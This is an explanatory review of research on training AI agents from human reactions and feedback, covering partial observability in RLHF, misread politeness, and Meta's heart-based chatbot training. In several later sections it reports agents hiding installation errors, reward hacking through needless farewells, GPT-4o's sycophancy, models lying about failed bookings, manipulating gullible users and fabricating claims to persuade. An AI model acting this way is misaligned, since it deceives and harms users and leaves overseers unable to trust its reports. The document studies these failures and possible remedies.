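Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluation is partly at fault. They inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in code or leaving out a crucial detail. A model then revised each answer with either no feedback or feedback that explained how to fix the error. The larger of two models fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The smaller model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of fixed errors by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

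Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had another language model compare the revisions. For the larger model, it preferred the revision made without feedback in 38% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27%, and rated the rest as ties. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed an error, the judge chose it in just 55% of cases. For the smaller model, that figure was 81%, probably because the errors a weak model left uncorrected were easier for a strong judge to spot. The judges also tended to favour improvements in style over corrections of content.

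This is good evidence that a language model can overlook a correction that a user would notice. The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But the program that counted them checked whether the revision did what the user had asked, and a model that has read the request can do that more easily. The program's judgments also agreed poorly with a human annotator's. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors.

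The reply is also about revising answers, whereas Liu and colleagues' most damaging result is about training. A general bias against feedback can't explain that result by itself, because GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and training with the complaints scored better on one of them. The bias could still account for part of the loss if GPT-4 misses more corrections on harder questions, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' findings would suggest.

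### Feedback that applies to one user

Some accurate feedback should not change how a model answers everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If a model learns to give the vegan recipe in response to the original request, its answer will be better for her but worse for most other people. They used a language model to check feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 48% of the feedback as something that should apply to every user who asked the same question.

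The rest of the feedback can still help a model adapt to the person who gave it. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their hindsight method with a simulated user who preferred short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, the adapted model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. However, the same language model played the user and judged the answers, so it may have been unusually good at recognising what it had asked for as the user.

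In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and update only a stored profile of the user. Words such as "incorrect" lower the score of the previous exchange, words such as "thanks" raise it, and a change of topic makes the score count for less. The scores determine which of the user's recorded preferences the system adds to later prompts. With simulated users, this mainly reduced the effort of correcting the model and had little effect on how many tasks it completed. Because each profile belongs to one person, a request for vegan recipes would not change the recipes suggested to anyone else.

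## Does the observer know what the agent did?

People react to what they believe an agent did, and they can be wrong about it. This mistake comes before any the robot makes in interpreting the reaction, and the robot can misread a teacher's intent even when she saw everything it did.

Suppose the home robot puts the half-full glass of tea in the fridge. The person on the sofa hears water running, thinks the robot has poured her tea away, and frowns. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that she wants the glass left alone and 0.5 to the hypothesis that she minds only waste. As in the earlier example, a person frowns with probability 0.6 if she objects to what she thinks has happened, and with probability 0.1 if she doesn't.

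If the robot assumes she saw everything, it will reason that someone who minds only waste would not object to tea in the fridge. Her frown then raises its belief that she wants the glass left alone to 0.86, as before.

But she thinks the tea is gone, so she would frown with probability 0.6 under either hypothesis:

P(wants it left alone | frown) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.5

Her frown therefore gives no reason to favour either hypothesis. If the same misunderstanding happens on three evenings, the first robot will assign a probability of more than 99% to her wanting her glass left alone, although the correct probability is still 50%.

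A robot that can't tell whether the observer misunderstood can allow for both possibilities. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a misunderstanding, it calculates that someone who minds only waste would frown with probability 0.35, and its belief rises only to 0.63.

### When training rewards appearances

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied how such mistakes affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that includes the simulated backflip system. Standard RLHF assumes that people fully saw both behaviours they compared.

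In Lang and colleagues' model, the person sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file. She has a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of events *s* that might lie behind it. If G(s) is the true return of a sequence, she judges by the average return under her belief:

G_obs = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The algorithm treats her answers as evidence about G when they are evidence about G_obs, so training favours the behaviour that looks best to her.

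In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. It can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same empty log as no attempt. Suppose that installation succeeds 70% of the time and success is worth 5. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. The table shows how each option looks to a user who thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability 0.1, and to one who thinks the probability is 0.9. The figures are invented.

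| What the assistant does | True value | Looks to a trusting user (0.1) | Looks to a suspicious user (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

With the trusting user, the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent's behaviour looks better than the best policy's would and the person overestimates it by more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The same incentive exists whenever customers thank an agent because they can't see that it failed.

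More suspicion helps in this case but can do harm in another. A successful installation of NumPy, a package for numerical work, leaves no message in the log unless the assistant turns on a long report that the user would rather not read. A user who suspects that silence means the assistant did nothing will reward it for producing the report. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for cases where an agent gives up real value to keep the person from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

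They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if training settles on a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. The reason is simple arithmetic. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If a policy appears to have a higher value than the best policy but actually has a lower one, it must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy does. The result also covers DPO, which Jin and colleagues used to train a chatbot on users' replies, because DPO also fits a model to people's judgements.

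A person who saw nothing would still give correct feedback if she knew the agent's exact policy, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly. She could then calculate how well the policy does on average, but few people know an agent that well.

### Differences that feedback cannot reveal

A designer who knows what the observer believed can build those beliefs into the learning algorithm. This removes the false assumption, but the algorithm may still not learn everything the observer wants.

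When people see everything, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every behaviour up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. When they see only part, Lang and colleagues show that further uncertainty, which they call the ambiguity, can remain. Suppose the person finds her glass gone and always thinks it equally likely that the robot put the tea in the fridge or poured it down the sink. If the fridge is worth 0 to her and the sink −2, the missing glass is worth −1 on average, the same as if the fridge were worth −2 and the sink 0. Her reactions are identical in both cases, so however many the robot observes, it could still conclude that she prefers her tea poured away to having it put in the fridge.

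The ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, the set of changes to the returns that average to zero under each of the observer's beliefs (ker B) and that some reward function could produce (im Γ).

The CUDA example has this problem, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The user's feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, so an algorithm could give a very high value to succeeding with errors suppressed. The NumPy example doesn't have this ambiguity, and the user's feedback is enough to work out the returns.

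Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four settings, and training that took the beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck because their theory predicted that some ambiguity remained. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. If ambiguity remains, even an algorithm that models the person's beliefs correctly can choose returns that lead to a worse policy than ordinary training would.

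### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people watching a robot think in terms of features, such as whether it grasped a ball. Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. They describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and the people judging the videos sometimes thought it had succeeded when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the agent knew about this mistake, it could treat their approval as praise for grasping instead of for hovering.

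Their formal belief model has four parts:

- a list of features that matter to the person
- a rule that gives the features truly present in each behaviour, which they call the ontology
- a rule that gives the features she believes are present in each observation
- the range of likes and dislikes that the designer considers possible

The true value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the observer likes that feature. Her feedback is the same sum, but it uses the features she believes the behaviour has. An agent that knows the model can therefore use her feedback to work out how much she likes each feature, then apply those preferences to the behaviour's true features.

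Lang and Forré illustrate this with a person who evaluates code. The table shows how strongly she believes each feature is present in five blocks of code. Block D contains a security vulnerability that she missed.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

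If the observer evaluates only blocks A to D, she never thinks she is looking at a vulnerability, so her feedback contains no information about how much she dislikes them. Even a scoring rule that rewards vulnerabilities would fit her feedback. Block E provides the missing information because she notices its vulnerability. Suppose she gives D a score of 2 and E a score of −3. She believes they differ only in the vulnerability, so a vulnerability must lower her score by 5. The agent knows that D has one too, so it can correct D's score from 2 to −3 even though she never discovered her mistake.

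Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. One sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features the person believes she sees in various observations. In practice, she has to recognise every important feature at least sometimes, and in enough different combinations to separate them. Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. For example, if a designer knows that a child dislikes moral lessons as much as he likes scary stories, the child needs to judge fewer stories.

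### Belief model covering

A designer rarely knows which features a person has in mind, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. A substitute covers the true model if, for any likes and dislikes the true model allows, some setting of the substitute matches the true model's value for every behaviour and its feedback on every observation. The two models can use completely different features. If the substitute is also complete, the agent can use it to infer the correct values.

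The substitute model must be flexible enough to cover the true model, but extra flexibility can bring back the ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this with a hand that has to press a button in a grid of four cells. The observer looks from below, so she can see whether the hand is to the left or right but not how high it is. A model that gives pressing a separate value in every arrangement of hand and button covers her true beliefs. But it could assign +1 to pressing in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image, and these values would cancel out in all her feedback. Requiring the model to give a scene the same value when it is rotated or reflected removes the ambiguity.

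Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. Such a network turns its input into a long list of internal numbers, and earlier research suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of these numbers. The proposal has three steps:

1. Give the network what the person saw, using a version of the network that misses what she would miss.
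2. Find the weights on its internal numbers that best predict her feedback.
3. Give a fully capable version of the network the agent's complete behaviour, and use the same weights to score it.

For the code evaluator, the restricted version should overlook the vulnerability in block D, while the full version should notice it.

Nobody has tested the proposal, and Lang and Forré consider the first step its most speculative part. If the person can't see some of the information, they suggest giving the same network only what she sees. If she sees everything but doesn't understand it, they suggest telling the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. But a network can imitate a person's answers while still representing internally what she misses, and the proposal relies on the internal numbers. An earlier version might also miss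 different things than a person would.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An observer can see exactly what an agent did and still be wrong about what it can do. For example, someone who has watched a robot drop a glass may frown when it lifts a full one, even though it has since learned to carry full glasses safely.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a poor one. Like MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH, the paper models feedback as an advantage. But it calculates the advantage from how the observer expects the agent to behave after training, while COACH uses the agent's current policy.

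One experiment tested whether such expectations matter by recruiting people online to help improve a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

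People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash gave the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the other did. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so it may not represent less certain judgements. After the videos, the crash group's comments about the car's skills were more negative, which fits the idea that the crash video changed people's beliefs about the car. But the video may also have made them more cautious about driving in general.

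Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to test whether wrong expectations lead to worse agents. An agent crossed a grid with two deadly cliff cells and, with a fixed probability, made a random move instead of the one it intended. A simulated observer compared routes based on her own assumption about this probability. The table gives the average return after training:

| Observer assumes | Agent never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 30% | Errs 50% |
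|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. For the agent that erred 10% of the time, assuming a perfect agent worked better. The same assumption led the two agents that erred most often to walk too close to the cliffs, but they lost only about 0.4 and 1.1 points. Assuming that a perfect agent would err lowered the result by at least 4.4 points.

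The study therefore supports the limited conclusion that observers should judge an action by what the agent will be able to do after training, which may differ from both its current ability and perfect performance. That future ability is hard to predict, even for the designer.

### What people infer from watching an agent learn

Observers also form ideas about an agent's goals and reasoning. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine they were teaching an agent, then showed them videos of it learning. The viewers' feedback could not influence what they saw. In the first study, nine people commented aloud on an agent crossing a frozen lake. In the second, 34 people completed a questionnaire about a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine towards a patient.

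The viewers commented mainly on the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Their estimates of how much the robots had learned closely followed the robots' actual progress. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that people are good at judging a learner's ability.

Observers were less reliable about the reasons for the agent's behaviour. In the lake task, one goal they inferred was to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the agent's reward function did not include safety. In the second study, 90 comments described the robots as choosing actions based on expected outcomes, for instance by calculating the right path, while 49 described their choices as random or undirected. The cleaning robot used a simple form of Q-learning, which stores a value for each action and doesn't plan a route.

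Such mistakes could affect feedback. An observer who thinks the cleaning robot is being careful might praise it for a slow detour that it took by accident. But Hilpert and colleagues did not measure how people's inferences changed their feedback. They also asked viewers directly what goals and knowledge the robot had and, in the first study, what was going on in the agent's "brain". These questions encourage people to describe the agent as having goals and knowledge.

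### Four remedies and their costs

Designers can try to prevent false beliefs or allow for them when interpreting the reaction.

| Remedy | What the robot does about the tea | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show more of the behaviour | Opens the fridge and shows her the glass | The observer's time and attention |
| Correct her beliefs | Tells her the tea is in the fridge | Someone must know the truth, and she must believe it |
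| Model her beliefs | Works out that she thinks the tea is gone | A belief model for each observer, which may be wrong |
| Wait for the consequences | Learns from her reaction after she opens the fridge | Delay, and more doubt about which action the reaction concerns |

Showing the observer more of what the agent did has the strongest theoretical support, because full observation removes the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues describe. But few people will read thousands of lines of a log, and a robot that interrupts someone to show them everything it did well is overjustifying its behaviour. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations based on everything the agent did, which take more effort, with many easier ones based on part of it. The example of the code blocks also suggests that observers don't have to understand every case, provided that they recognise each important feature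 in some cases and the designer knows what they believed in the rest. More information won't help an observer who can see a flaw but doesn't recognise it. The observer could also question the agent about what it did, but getting an AI system to reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem.

Correcting beliefs can take much less effort, since one sentence about the fridge would clear up the misunderstanding over the tea. For beliefs about ability, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling observers about an agent's known limitations or regularly showing them its latest behaviour. Their driving study shows that a short video can shift people's preferences, but they did not train an agent on those preferences, so they have not shown that better-informed people produce better agents. People without technical expertise may also be unable to use technical explanations. The videos moved preferences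 towards either speed or caution, so a designer could use the same technique to mislead observers.

Modelling the observer's beliefs requires nothing extra from her, so it is attractive when she can't check the agent's work herself. It is supported only by proofs and a few very small simulations in which the algorithm knew the person's beliefs. At home, the robot would have to infer those beliefs, for example by working out from the sound of running water that she thinks her tea is gone. If it wrongly decides that she misunderstood, it will discount a frown at what it actually did.

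If the observer waits to see the consequences before reacting, they can correct her mistaken beliefs about what the agent did. She opens the fridge, finds her tea and smiles or doesn't. *RLHS* (2025) introduces a faster version for language models, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Before evaluating an answer, people or programs see a simulation of what might happen if someone followed it. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this method produced significantly more useful models than training on immediate feedback did, and users remained highly satisfied. This evidence is more direct than the evidence for the other remedies because it concerns the quality of the trained models and includes human participants.

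Feedback given in hindsight lacks the promptness that made credit assignment easy in TAMER. By the time the person opens the fridge, the robot may have done fifty other things. She may also blame the robot for bad luck, such as a power cut that spoiled the tea. A simulation avoids the wait, but its outcomes have to be realistic, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may be inadequate for long, multi-stage processes. The observer may never see some consequences. Someone who approved code with a vulnerability could use it for years and remain satisfied if nobody exploits the vulnerability.

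## Do reactions stay trustworthy once an agent is trained on them?

The person on the sofa usually thanks her robot when it has done something useful, so the number of times she thanks it is a fair measure of how well it works. If the robot learns from those thanks, the count can become misleading. She may thank it for trying after it has failed, which teaches it to repeat the failure. It may learn that a cheerful announcement gets more thanks than a clean table. Or it may change what she expects, for instance by doing so little for a week that she thanks it for clearing away a single cup.

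Decoding her reactions more accurately helps only when she thanks the robot out of politeness. Her thanks for the announcement and the cup are sincere, so even a perfect decoder would classify them as approval.

### Polite thanks for a failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language models that did tasks each day and were trained on that day's work each night. It covers 127 runs of up to a year, most of them in WebShop, a simulated online shop. There, the model received 30 requests a day and had 15 steps to find and buy a suitable product for each. A simulated customer then reacted to each attempt. At night, a judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and the system trained a small add-on to the model to imitate them, along with lessons from recent nights. A regular exam on 50 other requests, scored from 0 to 100, tracked the model's progress.

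With a judge that knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. No deployed system has such a judge, so this is an upper bound. When the model judged its own attempts after reading the customer's words, the score averaged 45 on day 7 and 23 on day 14. Five more runs of this kind lasted a year and ended at an average of 5.

Kongsilp therefore gave the job to a separate model that received the request and the customer's reaction but not the agent's actions. This model stayed frozen throughout the run. The first version worked with customers who reacted plainly to the outcome. It averaged 40 on day 14, although it found at most seven lessons in each run.

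The next experiment used customers who behaved more like people. When the agent bought nothing, about half gave up, often politely. Of the five runs with a second version of the reader, two reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

Each of those three runs had trained that night on one to three attempts that ended politely without a purchase. In one, a customer asked for loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, so the agent trained on that attempt. Such lessons are especially harmful in this shop because completing the purchase is nearly all that a successful agent learns there. Before training, the agents bought something in only 19% of exam tasks. By day 14, agents trained on true outcomes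 bought something in 99% of them, while collapsed agents did so in 4%.

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows why the first nights are so risky. Suppose the agent succeeds in 4 of 30 attempts, and 13 of its 26 failures end in a polite give-up. The reader recognises 12% of the successes and misreads the reactions to 16% of the give-ups as approval. On average it accepts 0.5 successes and 2.1 failures, so about four out of five lessons are wrong. Now suppose the agent succeeds in 27 attempts, and half of its three failures end in a give-up. The same reader accepts 3.2 successes and 0.2 failures, so only 7% of the lessons are wrong. The reader's error rates are the same in both cases, but a weak agent gives it more failures to misread, and training on those failures weakens the agent further.

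### Waiting for a clear verdict

The third version of the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If so, it rates how favorable the verdict is. It treats sarcasm, grudging acceptance, silence and thanks for the effort as unclear, and the agent learns nothing from them.

| | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Give-ups and polite complaints read as success | 15.8% | 1.0% |
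| Plain acceptances read as approval | 70% | 59% |
| Runs that collapsed | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Scores of the other runs on day 14 | 55 and 57 | 53 to 60 |

Four of the five runs with the third version were therefore close to the upper bound of 63 after two weeks. The fifth had learned from a single give-up on the first night. But by day 60, the four had dropped to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. That was about the level of agents that judged themselves.

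Kongsilp doesn't know why these agents declined. Clear approval was rare, so they learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for agents trained on true outcomes. That shortage may explain the decline, but most runs with the first version learned from even fewer attempts and still held their gains for two weeks. Letting agents trained on true outcomes learn from only two attempts a day would help settle the question.

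Interpreting a customer's reaction correctly can't help when the customer is mistaken about the result. Kongsilp also tested the third version on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database that records the result. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and sincerely thanked it, although it had not completed the task. The reader interpreted such thanks correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures.

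After 30 days, the exam success rate of the larger model (1.7 billion parameters) trained on reactions had fallen from 23% to 4%. Misplaced thanks can't explain the whole fall, because agents trained on true outcomes also fell, to 13%. Learning only from successes may have narrowed the agents' skills, since about three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The difference was clearer on airline tasks, which both groups had practised, with agents trained on true outcomes ending at 35% and those trained on reactions at 2%.

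Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a higher share of failed attempts among the lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp concedes that this is partly circular, since a collapsed agent produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, because every run starts from about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs in the main experiments with a separate reader, the agent learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and its agent had never learned anything.

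The study's only author is affiliated with a company that funded it. All the users were simulated, and he designed the shopping customers. The third reader was not an independent test of the remedy, because its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers customer's farewell. Real customers may be more or less polite than the simulated ones, and a larger agent might judge itself more accurately. But a larger reader might not solve the problem. The model that labelled the readers' training examples had 32 billion parameters, and it still mislabelled as approval about half of the polite complaints it had written.

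### Learning to please

A heart reaction to a chatbot's message is less ambiguous than polite thanks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to receive more of these hearts. Users give one to about 0.1% of messages. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict whether a message would receive one.

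The predictions worked very well for comparing existing chatbots. Across ten versions, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts when users tried them. But Meta had not directly trained any of these versions to earn hearts.

The researchers then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

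| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000.

Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Before training, a farewell was a reasonable sign that a conversation had gone well. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye in reply after reply. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

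The farewells probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" still earned twice as many hearts as average, raising the share of such messages by 2 percentage points would add only about 2% to the total. More of the gain may have come from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

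The live test measured success by the number of hearts, which was also the training target, so it can't show whether users were better off. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. That link came from observing users, so it may not hold for a chatbot trained to get hearts. The helpfulness score, which reflects expert annotators' judgements, fell. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

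A similar weakness in testing affected a much larger release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

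OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a more detailed account of the update, which had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the model's memory of users may also have contributed. The account gives no results for a version trained without the ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

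Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' reactions. It uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in such trials, so a model that has learned to earn better ratings will tend to pass. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

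### When the agent changes the observer

An agent can also get better reactions by changing what people do or believe. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users tried the harmful activity.

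In other settings, the model learned to please users by encouraging those who wanted to take drugs or commit violence and by agreeing with extreme political opinions. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, much as the assistant in Lang and colleagues' theory learned to hide errors.

A model can learn bad behaviour even if very few users reward it. In one experiment in a therapy-like setting, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because it lost no reward by behaving well with most users, training did not push it to treat everyone alike. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

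Williams and colleagues found similar problems in several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. However, all the users were programs, and the researchers call the smoking scenario unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of feedback can teach a model, but not how many real users would give it.

A later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), made influence itself the goal. A language model prosecuted historical cases from London's Old Bailey court using a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played the juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was mainly the total change in that probability.

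With a juror whose belief started at 0.1, training raised the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Trained models also invented more claims in two tasks they had not practised, selling a house and giving nutritional advice. Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Not all the inventions were deliberate lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked.

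*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on how language models influence people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work. The experiments don't test whether training on people's reactions makes these tactics more frequent or more effective.

### Should an agent manage people's perceptions?

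Some researchers think agents should influence people on purpose. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that whatever an agent does affects people's trust and expectations, so it should take those effects into account. For example, a robot that has lost someone's trust might slow down, giving up some efficiency to repair the relationship.

In their proposal, the situation has two parts, s = (e, p). The agent can observe e, the state of the task, but not p, the person's state of mind, including her trust, expectations and comfort. It estimates p from her words, face and posture, and predicts how each action would change it. The reward also has two parts:

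R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩

The first rewards progress on the task, and the second rewards the person's satisfaction. The agent has to strike a balance between them.

People judge results against their expectations. Tsoi and colleagues note that people often prefer performance that improves to performance that declines, even when the total achieved is the same. A far-sighted agent rewarded for satisfying people may therefore gain by starting badly. In a study by MacGlashan and colleagues, participants on average praised a virtual dog that had improved and criticised one that had got worse, although both were now behaving the same way.

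Tsoi and colleagues recognise that an agent able to influence someone's state of mind for good can use the same ability for harm, a danger they call influential inseparability. They argue that ignoring this influence doesn't remove it and leaves designers unable to restrict it. They suggest two safeguards but have built neither. If the agent represents trust explicitly, a designer could limit how quickly its actions may change that trust, or add a penalty to protect the person's autonomy.

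Their only experimental support is a preliminary study in which students steered a four-legged robot competently or incompetently, as instructed. Observers who did not know the instructions rated competence, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the instructions. This shows that people notice how well a robot moves, but not that a robot can manage their trust safely.

The claim that an agent can't avoid influencing people is convincing, but it is a better reason to predict a person's state of mind than to reward the agent for changing it. A robot could use such predictions to notice that someone wrongly thinks her tea is gone and correct her, while being rewarded only for its task.

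### What the remedies can prevent

Ignoring unclear reactions helps against politeness, but it also discards most genuine approval. The four agents that did well with Kongsilp's third reader learned from only 10 to 13% of their good attempts. An agent might have even less to learn from with real chatbot users, who rarely praise an answer. Ignoring unclear reactions also doesn't help against flattery, because a flattered user may express her approval very clearly.

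Keeping the reader frozen and separate prevents the agent from lowering the standard it uses to judge itself. Kongsilp's first reader was 82.6% accurate on a fixed set of reactions at the start and 82.8% after two weeks. But the agent can still learn to produce whatever the reader overrates. Meta's reward model was also separate from the chatbot, and the chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often. A frozen reader can't adjust when farewells stop being informative. Retraining it on newer conversations might correct this, but it would then also learn from users the chatbot had influenced.

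The strongest evidence favours making a verified outcome the main objective and using reactions as a supplement. In Kongsilp's year-long experiment, the single agent trained on true outcomes scored between 55 and 64 from the second week to the end. The FACA method for customer-service agents follows this principle, giving reactions half the weight of the final result. A program can check whether a booking exists, but there is no such check for a conversation held mainly for companionship, one of the areas where Meta's hearts increased most.

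Designers can also limit how strongly they train an agent on reactions. With Meta's lower weight, hearts rose about a third as much as with the higher weight, and helpfulness fell a quarter as much. The researchers saw no repeated goodbyes from that version, although "bye" still became almost three times as common. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they have not tested this.

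Restrictions aimed at particular behaviours have had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, their chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy-like setting but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Wei and colleagues found the best balance between persuasion and honesty when they combined guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misaligned methods. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

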